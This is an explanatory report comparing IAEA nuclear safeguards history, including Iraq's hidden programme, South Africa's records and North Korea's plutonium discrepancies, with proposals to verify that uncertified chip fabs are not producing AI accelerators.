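# Undeclared Nuclear Sites, the IAEA Additional Protocol and the Verification of Uncertified Chip Fabs

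## Nuclear inspection and AI chip production: the background

AI accelerators are the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Some proposals for governing AI would let only certified chip factories, or fabs, make them. Inspectors would approve these fabs and keep visiting them under an agreement or a law on AI chips. Even if those visits worked well, they would not show whether any other fab was making accelerators.

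Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the problem of undeclared sites for more than thirty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear activity to check that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. That year they learned that Iraq had been running a weapons programme hidden from them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that the nuclear record is a fair guide for AI, because inspectors in both fields have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, cope with well-funded cheats and count items with civilian uses across a whole country. Baker also expected states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI because in 2023 they considered it less dangerous than nuclear weapons, though that could change.

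### Fissile material and the two ways to get it

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when even a slow neutron hits them. Very little of it occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which is not fissile, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which is. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, occurs naturally only in traces.

One route to a bomb is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Most enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards, and pass the lighter fraction through a long chain of these machines. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent, but the same kind of machine produces both. The other route is to separate plutonium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons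 and decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which a reprocessing plant then extracts chemically from the spent fuel. A centrifuge plant is harder to find because it can fit in an ordinary-looking industrial building, whereas the plutonium route requires a reactor and heavily shielded chemical works.

Inspectors need to know how much material matters and how fast a state could use it. The IAEA (2022) works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude the making of a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

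- 7 to 10 days from plutonium or high enriched uranium metal
- one to three weeks from their pure compounds
- one to three months from plutonium still inside spent fuel
- three to twelve months from natural or low enriched uranium

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every conversion and manufacturing plant it needs. This assumption is pessimistic because it allows that inspectors may have missed something.

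### Declarations, and two ways they can be wrong

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. In return it keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy. The treaty therefore allows such a state to run an enrichment plant as long as it reports the plant and does not use the product in weapons.

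The details sit in a comprehensive safeguards agreement between each state and the IAEA, on a model text of 1972 known as INFCIRC/153. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for its checking measures. The state first sends in a report of all its nuclear material. The IAEA turns that into an inventory, and plant operators then report every change. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and review camera footage. At intervals they close the books on each part of a plant:

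material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, its books should show 90 kg. If a physical count finds 89.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal because measurements have errors and material sticks to pipes and filters, but a large difference, or a run of small ones in the same direction, needs an explanation.

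This arithmetic tests whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because uranium that was never recorded causes no discrepancy in the accounts. A state could keep perfect accounts for one plant while running a second, with its own uranium, that appears in none of its declarations. The IAEA calls the second plant undeclared, meaning that the state had a duty to report it and did not.

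Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform programme in the 1990s, wrote in the agency's bulletin (2003) that inspectors used to verify a state's first report for correctness, then move from site to site, tacitly assuming that the report was complete. The agreements had always covered all of a state's nuclear material, so the weakness lay mainly in practice and in the tools available. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although every one of the weapon programmes came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger system that followed, but a successful concealment would not be in the record, which contains only a handful of serious attempts.

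To judge whether a state's declaration is complete, analysts compare it with everything else they can learn, including equipment imports, scientific papers, satellite images, dust samples and tips from other governments, and follow up on anything that does not fit. They have no formula that can settle the question. Hooper thought this process could not work well without a high level of cooperation from the state.

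Ruling out undeclared sites can reduce the work of inspecting declared ones. Hooper explained in the same IAEA article that inspectors had checked plutonium in spent fuel every three months because they could not rule out a hidden reprocessing plant ready to receive it. Once the agency is satisfied that a state has no such plant, it can check once a year instead.

The IAEA reports the results of the two tests separately. For 2024 it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. For 61 other states that had accepted the same wider inspection powers, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. An EU statement to the agency's board in 2026 still gave the first figure as 75.

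The agency may also be unable to check whether a declaration is correct. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), had still not let inspectors into it in November 2026.

### How an accelerator is made, and by whom

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A fab builds circuits on it layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern with light in a step called lithography. The finest patterns generally need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The finished wafer is then cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

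Memory companies meanwhile stack thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can supply data fast enough to keep a logic die busy. In packaging, one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks go side by side on a base with very dense wiring. After testing, the package is mounted on a board, which goes into a server.

Few companies can do any of this at the leading edge. The fullest short account comes from notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that building artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction. According to those notes:

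- Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips.
- Two or three companies dominate HBM. The established makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines.

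TSMC also packages many of the accelerators whose dies it makes. The most important exception to its dominance is in China, where SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei's accelerators. The notes are advocacy, so their judgement that this supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate" deserves some caution. The count of plants will also go out of date quickly, because each generation of chips tends to move to a newer process.

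Phone processors come off the same kind of production line as AI chips. According to the draft-treaty notes, the finished products are easy to tell apart because an accelerator has a large amount of HBM and many circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI computation. Telling them apart inside a fab is harder. The memory is added to the die only at packaging, so an inspector would have to recognise an accelerator from the layout of the die alone.

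Unlike an undeclared nuclear plant, which is secret by definition, an uncertified fab need not be hidden. Most of the world's fabs would have no reason to seek certification, because they make chips for cars, phones or washing machines, and their addresses are public. An illicit accelerator could come from a secret building or from a few unreported production runs in a well-known fab. The three things that IAEA inspectors try to detect under a comprehensive agreement carry over to chips roughly as follows.

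| What IAEA inspectors try to detect | Chip counterpart |
|---|---|
| Declared material leaving peaceful use | Dies or finished accelerators vanishing from a certified fab's records |
| Unreported production at a declared site | A certified fab processing wafers that it does not report |
| Undeclared material or activity anywhere in the state | An uncertified fab, secret or well known, making accelerator dies |

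Counting wafers and chips at certified fabs would deal with the first two rows. The third row is the completeness problem.

### What certification would be for

Certification in this sense is a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the more detailed plans it would fit into, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that finds existing AI chips, tracks new ones from the factory onwards and monitors their use. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

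The plan bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and forbids anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators outside a monitored site. If an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A single 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty dies the size of the H100's, so one wafer could supply 16 working chips even if half its dies failed. Frontier AI development takes thousands of accelerators, however, so a secret source of chips would matter most if it could keep producing.

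Besides counting the chips they make, certified fabs could build in verification features that let an inspector check where each chip is or what it is doing. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, then developing tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would permit more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. Baker's argument that AI treaties are feasible relies on similar mechanisms. Baker stresses that inspectors would still have to confirm that each mechanism was present and intact, and that the methods for doing so need more research.

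Both schemes work only if buyers have no other source of chips. An accelerator from an uncertified fab would lack these features and would not be listed in any register. The more burdensome the features became, the more a buyer might pay for a chip without them.

Even under a total ban on new AI chips, someone would have to check that the remaining fabs were making only other kinds of chip. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website consider such a ban as a fallback and conclude that it would lower the risk of chips being diverted but would also prevent all their harmless uses.

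A secret fab would depend on outside supplies, as a secret enrichment plant does. It would need lithography machines, and its dies would need memory and packaging before they were much use. For that reason the treaty notes propose watching HBM production, packaging, testing and server assembly as well as the logic fabs. The nuclear history that bears on all this turns on four episodes:

- Iraq, 1991: after the Gulf War the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme and, as the US Department of Energy (2021) records in its timeline, reported Iraq to the UN Security Council.
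- North Korea, 1992–94: inspectors' findings did not match the country's first declaration, and it refused them access to two further sites.
- The Additional Protocol, 1997: the IAEA's board approved a model agreement under which states report more and open more places to inspectors at short notice.
- Iran, 2002–2026: the exposure of undeclared nuclear sites began a dispute that continues. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

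## Deciding what must be declared: Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They missed a weapons programme that was partly on the same site, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

### What safeguards covered before 1991

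A comprehensive safeguards agreement aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (IAEA, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, 1972). Diversion means moving material out of its declared peaceful use. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could have turned the material into bomb parts, so inspectors check material that would take weeks to convert more often than material that would take many months. Baker gives the usual intervals between checks as one, three or twelve months. Baker also mentions critics who think that a state could make a bomb with an eighth to a half of a significant quantity, and that modern plants enrich uranium too quickly for these intervals to be short enough.

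The main tool was accounting, which the agency applied separately to each "material balance area", a zone in which the operator could measure everything that went in or out. The agency's conclusion for each area gave the amount of material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure. Seals and surveillance devices covered the time between visits. A seal on a store shows whether anybody has opened it, and a camera beside a fuel pond records any container that leaves. An IAEA paper for its 1989 General Conference also lists monitors of movement, radiation and power.

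Inspectors cannot measure the contents of every container, so they take a random sample. According to Baker, the agency wants a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants one significant quantity, 8 kg, has to empty four of them. If inspectors measure n containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is

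(100 − n)(99 − n)(98 − n)(97 − n) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97)

If inspectors sample 44 containers, the chance of a miss is about 9 per cent, and with 52 it falls just below 5 per cent. The state might instead take 1 kg from each of eight containers. A sample of 25 would then probably include at least one of the eight, but the inspectors would need instruments precise enough to show that the container was half empty. They therefore measure many containers roughly and a smaller number precisely. Like the accounts, a sample covers only what the state has declared.

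The model agreement also limited the inspectors. On routine inspections they could see only the records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state had fixed in advance for each plant. They usually had to give a day's notice, or a week's for less sensitive plants, although they could make some visits unannounced. A state could turn down individual inspectors. Inspection time was capped, at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. The agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed, and a state could insist that inspectors study sensitive plant designs on its own premises. If the agency found a state's information inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection, but it had to consult the state first and needed its agreement to go anywhere new. Only the agency's board could demand access, by deciding that it was essential and urgent.

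Most important for Iraq, the duty to declare depended on nuclear material. Mining and ore processing were outside safeguards, and the full procedures began once uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A state had to describe a new plant before nuclear material entered it, and in practice the deadline was usually only 180 days beforehand. A factory that made centrifuges but held no uranium did not have to be declared.

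Governments wanted it this way for several reasons. Many feared inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. The large uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. Countries without nuclear weapons thought inspections would put them at a disadvantage in the reactor business, until the nuclear-weapon states offered to have their own commercial plants inspected too.

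Baker collects four explanations from specialists for how negotiators treated secret plants. They suggest that negotiators trusted intelligence agencies to find and report such plants, believed that few countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone, knew of no good detection method, and thought it politically impossible to let inspectors go anywhere they liked. Baker warns that the specialists give little or no evidence for these explanations. The agreement does show a fear of intrusion, since its opening articles require the agency to avoid "undue interference" in a state's nuclear activities.

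### The search for the hidden programme

Before the war, the declared part of Tuwaitha consisted of two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together made up not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Israel had bombed a reactor there in 1981, and Iraq had surrounded the site with earth banks 30 to 40 metres high to protect it from air attack. The banks also blocked the view. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, recalled in an interview in the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that escorts used to take inspectors to only two or three buildings. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but Thorne wrote that the agency had no hard information and that national governments held what little existed.

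After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq gained powers that no safeguards agreement contained. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which obliged Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the plants connected with it. The resolution called on the IAEA to start inspecting at once and to plan within 45 days how to destroy, remove or disable what it found. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would do the same for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and would assist the IAEA.

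In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material, although inspectors had been checking its high enriched reactor fuel for years. Nine days later it admitted to some material and facilities that the agency had not known about, and now listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that produced uranium concentrate. According to a 1997 IAEA report, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has reproduced in part, Iraq still left out every site in the following table. The right-hand column shows how the terms of the 1972 model apply to each site. Resolution 687 covered all of the sites.

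| Site that Iraq left out | Purpose | Would the 1972 model have required a declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira | Making uranium compounds to feed enrichment | Yes, because it processed uranium |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment | Yes, once uranium was due to arrive |
| Al Sharqat | Planned duplicate of Tarmiya | Not until shortly before uranium arrived |
| Al Furat | Producing centrifuges | Not while it held no uranium |
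| Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa | Developing the weapon itself | Not while they held no nuclear material |

The first team of 35 reached Iraq in mid-May. Bombs had destroyed every important building at Tuwaitha. The inspectors soon located most of the declared material, including irradiated highly enriched fuel that Iraqi staff had moved to a farm during the bombing. Thorne remembered that the Iraqis readily revealed the farm, but Perricos remembered having to press them for it.

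On the rest of the site the team found stripped buildings. Somebody had wrecked a few of them further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had been there. The team also found signs of burned records. Iraq described Tarmiya, the other site the team visited, as a transformer factory. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that description. They could not tell what the site was for, but they took photographs.

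Veterans of the American bomb programme of the 1940s recognised the arrangement in the pictures. Perricos described one of them sorting the pictures into two piles. One pile showed a large hall with high ceilings, which would have enriched uranium to about 5 per cent, and the other showed a smaller hall that would have enriched it further. The veteran had seen the same arrangement at Oak Ridge, the wartime American enrichment site.

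Iraq's method was electromagnetic and used a machine called a calutron, which makes a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms and bends it with a magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they turn slightly more tightly and land in a separate collector. The radius of the curve depends on the square root of the atom's mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 per cent. Separating the atoms takes very large magnets and a great deal of electricity for a small yield. The United States gave up calutrons once it had a cheaper process, and in May 1991 the inspectors were looking for centrifuges. Thorne disagreed that calutrons were obsolete, since computers and the magnet technology of particle accelerators could make them far better if cost was not the main concern.

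Just after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The objects were calutron magnets, and the second inspection, from 22 June to 3 July, became a search for them. Guards at a military camp refused to let the inspectors in. They opened the gates three days later, after protests at the highest level, but the equipment was gone.

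When intelligence located it again, the team went to another large camp without telling anyone where it was going. The guards again refused entry. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit several miles away. Two others drove after it through village markets and onto a motorway, and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. Some had stalled, and many loads were only partly covered. The inspectors photographed them in detail.

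On 7 July, with a Security Council deadline approaching, Iraq handed over a much longer declaration. It acknowledged work on three enrichment methods (electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical) and on separating plutonium, while maintaining that it had complied with the NPT and its safeguards agreement. Nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported to the IAEA also came to light. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own phosphate fertiliser industry. Iraq had buried most of the enrichment equipment at sites across the desert, and the magnets' iron had proved too thick to blow up.

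Resolution 707, adopted on 15 August, ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes, for example in medicine, until the Council was satisfied that it had complied. In late September the sixth inspection team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents on weapon design. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for several days because the inspectors refused to return the papers. One document was a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of fissile material. Iraq admitted to weapons research in October.

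### How far Iraq had got

Iraq had a lot of natural uranium but very little material it could have used in a bomb. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the unreported stock came to about forty significant quantities. Iraq had secretly separated six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. The agency later concluded, in findings published by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq had made industrial quantities of calutron feed but had probably not made centrifuge feed beyond laboratory scale. Dillon (2002), in *L'AIEA en Iraq*, repeated the main finding that nothing indicated Iraq had succeeded in producing a weapon. Baker's statement that Iraq "nearly made nukes" therefore describes the scale of the effort better than the stock of material.

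The quickest route to a bomb, however, used the high enriched uranium in the fuel of Iraq's two declared reactors, not the secret plants. Several years after the war, Iraqi officials told the IAEA that they had begun a crash programme to build a bomb this way soon after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The agency judged that this could have shortened the time needed, if Iraq had solved the technical problems. It assumes that a state with every other part ready would need at most three months to turn such fuel into bomb parts. Iraq was not that far along, but inspectors came only every six months, so a better-prepared Iraq might have removed the fuel after one visit and finished before the next.

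Safeguards therefore had two weaknesses in Iraq. Inspectors visited declared material too rarely for a state that had prepared in secret, and nobody was looking for those preparations. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant mainly to help inspectors find undeclared work.

### A wider duty for chip factories

Part of Iraq's secrecy was an outright breach, since it processed uranium that it had never reported. The rest exploited gaps in the rules. Inspectors had no routine access to the neighbouring buildings, and Iraq did not have to declare a plant until uranium was about to reach it.

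A chip agreement under which companies declared only the lines on which they make accelerators would have the same gaps. An operator could run accelerator wafers in the building next door, or install a line of equal ability, describe it as a line for phone processors and switch it over later. To close these gaps, the duty to declare would have to cover:

- every building on the site of a certified fab and every building with a physical connection to it, whoever owns them
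- every other line that could make accelerator dies, whatever it makes at present
- new lines from the decision to build, well before the first wafer

A declaration need not lead to certification or frequent visits. Under nuclear safeguards, a state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts, up to a kilogram of fissile material and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Chip negotiators could similarly exempt production lines whose equipment is too old to print fine patterns, which would probably exclude most of the world's fabs. The exemption could not cover every line without EUV machines, because SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines.

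SMIC is also the best test of the rule about whole sites. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers automatically between the buildings, so that they work as a single fab for production. American export rules treated them as separate fabs. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips and was on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The other could import most equipment because it officially ran only older processes.

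A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a bridge lets it go to a machine in the second building for one step and come back. Patel and colleagues infer that this was happening, but they give no direct evidence that wafers or tools crossed for this purpose, and SemiAnalysis openly argues for tighter controls. The inference matters little for a declaration rule, because inspectors would treat the two buildings as one site, and SMIC would have to list the machines in both and account for every wafer on the track.

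The comparison with Tuwaitha has limits. Nobody had hidden the second SMIC building, and American officials could have drawn the boundary around both fabs. SMIC also had no duty to declare anything to them, since export controls restrict the seller and do not require the buyer to allow inspections.

Even a boundary around the whole site would be easy to evade. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab it likes. They mention other unlisted fabs next door to or across the street from listed ones, some of them in a network they link to Huawei. They conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume they cannot control how a machine is used once it is in the country. For declarations, this would mean a single national list covering machines in storage as well as those in use.

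### The American foundry rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that starts from what a production line can do. A foundry, which is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know who its real customer is. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through the Chinese firms Bitmain and Sophgo. Under the new rule, which lawyers and officials usually call the foundry due-diligence rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

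- The chip's designer has approved or authorised status with the department.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on the department's approved list does the packaging and confirms the same.

The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the typical density of the process by the area of the silicon. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors. The first list of approved packagers had about two dozen names. The rule took effect in January 2025. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls from the same week, but it left the foundry rule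 in force. As issued, the foundry rule automatically gave authorised status to designers based in Taiwan and in most countries allied with the United States until 13 April 2026, after which they would have to apply for approval.

The useful part of this for a certification scheme is the burden of proof. A foundry with the right process has to show that a die is harmless, and a company further down the supply chain has to confirm it. If American officials had applied the same presumption to SMIC's second building, SMIC would have had to prove that it ran only older processes there.

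The rule is still much weaker than an inspection regime because it relies on what companies attest, and no international inspector visits the packaging plant to count. It reaches firms that depend on American technology and markets, such as TSMC and its packagers, but it gives nobody a view inside SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei in China. A buyer can also stay below the limit on each chip and use more of them. Three chips with 29 billion transistors each have more transistors in total than an H100, although links between separate packages are slower than the wiring within one.

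### Where the comparison fails

The duty to declare nuclear material rests on a physical definition. Under the IAEA's statute, "special fissionable material" means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. A laboratory can measure whether a sample qualifies, and no engineer can redesign plutonium-239 to fall outside the definition and still work in a bomb.

AI chips have no such definition. They do the same arithmetic as many other processors, only faster, so regulators have to choose a speed at which the rules begin. American rules use total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The October 2022 controls covered chips that scored at least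 4,800 and had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower connections.

A year later the department dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, the score divided by the area of the die. The strictest controls now apply to a chip that scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Designers can still avoid the strictest controls by making a chip slower, or by spreading its circuits over more silicon to lower its density, and selling more chips.

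A factory can sometimes escape a threshold without changing its product. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2022 controls covered the Chinese memory maker CXMT because its process had a half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the circuit pattern, of 18 nanometres. In 2023 American officials changed how half-pitch is calculated, which put the same process just above the limit. CXMT, which had described the process as 17 or 18.5 nanometres, also renamed it 19. The process makes DRAM, the kind of memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory.

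Nuclear rules have arbitrary lines too. Neptunium-237 and some isotopes of americium could in principle fuel a bomb, but the IAEA's statute does not name them, and the agency monitors them under a separate scheme. If its board adds a material to the definition of nuclear material, the change applies under a state's existing agreement only if that state accepts it. The boundary between low and high enriched uranium, at 20 per cent, is also a convention. Inspectors can work with it because states must also account for uranium below 20 per cent, so a state that enriches declared material past the line has to explain where the starting material went.

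Chip negotiators could copy that arrangement by requiring fabs to report every die above a fairly low limit while restricting only the most powerful ones. Chips designed to fall just under the restriction would still appear in the records, and inspectors could see if one customer was buying unusual numbers of them. The records would also cover processors for laptops and expensive phones, so their makers would have to report production figures they now treat as commercial secrets, even though they sell nothing the agreement restricts.

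## Checking a first declaration: South Africa and North Korea

Once an agreement sets out what states have to report, each state files a first declaration of everything it already has. All later accounts start from that declaration, so material left out of it will never show up as a discrepancy. Inspectors can find the missing material only by working out how much the state made before they arrived.

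In the early 1990s, the IAEA had to check first declarations from South Africa and North Korea. Both countries had produced the kind of material used in bombs before they accepted full inspection. South Africa opened its records and sites to the inspectors. North Korea cooperated for a few months, then refused them the access they most needed.

### South Africa's records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and South Africa sent the IAEA its first report on 30 October. Its Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, had made high enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of nearly two years because of technical problems. A larger plant made low enriched fuel for a power station. The agency's member states asked it to check that the report was complete, and it appointed a team of senior safeguards staff.

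According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, which it had already closed. The team wanted more, so South Africa added the plant's uranium accounts, its electricity use since 1980, the records of the larger plant, figures for past imports and the losses managers had calculated for financial control. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The team could visit every place it asked to see. South Africa held back only the shipping documents for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers' identities.

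Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream to another without creating or destroying any, so the team could test the records with a balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Most of the uranium fed into an enrichment plant comes out as depleted uranium. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 710 kg of uranium-235. If a plant used this to make 500 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the product would contain 450 kg of uranium-235, and the remaining 99.5 tonnes should contain 260 kg, or 0.26 per cent by weight. If the operator had recorded 0.25 per cent, about 10 kg would be unaccounted for. That could be two-fifths of a significant quantity that had been hidden, or an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in measuring the depleted uranium.

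The team met this difficulty at both enrichment plants, where its balances did not close. The pilot plant's operators had measured their enriched uranium to the standards of the time but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, because it was worth little. The team therefore analysed many uranium samples and compared the accounts with electricity use, logs showing which parts of the plant had been running, and records of transfers between buildings. The results were consistent with the declared output, and in September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the first declaration was incomplete.

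South Africa had still not told the agency that it had built nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had on 24 March 1993. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes six finished devices and the uranium core of a seventh. The government had ordered their destruction in February 1990, and by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, all their uranium was back with the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Officials finished destroying the programme's documents the day before de Klerk's speech. Perricos recalled in his interview for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that the opening inventory included ingots of enriched uranium weighing "some hundreds of KGs".

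South Africa's declaration of material was apparently still sound, since the country had to report only the uranium it held, not how it had used it in the past. But the inspectors had learned little about the weapons programme on their own. Acting on information they had received, they had visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. They saw a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop, took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had never exploded a device there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. The team's 1992 report did not mention them.

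Four more visits followed that report. The team reviewed many thousands of records, including those for periods when the pilot plant had been shut, and the operators' explanations greatly reduced the gap in the balance. The team also estimated how much high enriched uranium the plant could have made, allowing for chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials. In September 1993 the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that this estimate was consistent with the declared amount. An audit of transfers to the weapons maker, Armscor, confirmed that all of the high enriched uranium had come back. Staff regarded the natural and depleted uranium sent to Armscor as ordinary metal, and nobody had kept records of it.

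By then the agency had sent 22 inspection missions and still had to resolve the larger plant's balance. Its director general, Hans Blix, later accepted a ploughshare that South Africa had made from part of a dismantled bomb. In the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*, he noted the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in this kind of work. South Africa had by then given the agency a standing invitation to any site connected with the old programme, so inspectors could go back if new information emerged.

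### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it filed its first report, which listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials said they had used the plant once, in 1990, to separate plutonium from damaged fuel rods from a small experimental reactor. They also reported separating a few grams in an experiment in 1975–77. Blix described the 1990 plutonium only as "a small quantity" when he briefed the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993).

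Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the plant. While fuel stays in the reactor, some of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises over time. A laboratory can compare that share with the operator's account of the fuel's history.

Chemists can also estimate when somebody separated the plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium at about 5 per cent a year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any in a sample has built up since then. If 9 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed, the separation took place about two years earlier.

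The waste contains traces of the same plutonium, so one batch of fuel, reprocessed in one campaign, should leave plutonium and waste that match each other and the fuel's history. From July 1992 the inspectors found that they did not match, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The composition of the waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and that of the declared plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, with the matching gloves still to be found. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing campaigns instead of one.

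The agency treated the detailed results as confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis. Blix told the Council that inconsistencies in first reports were common and usually cleared up on closer examination. Inspectors settled some minor ones in North Korea, but the major ones remained after months of questions.

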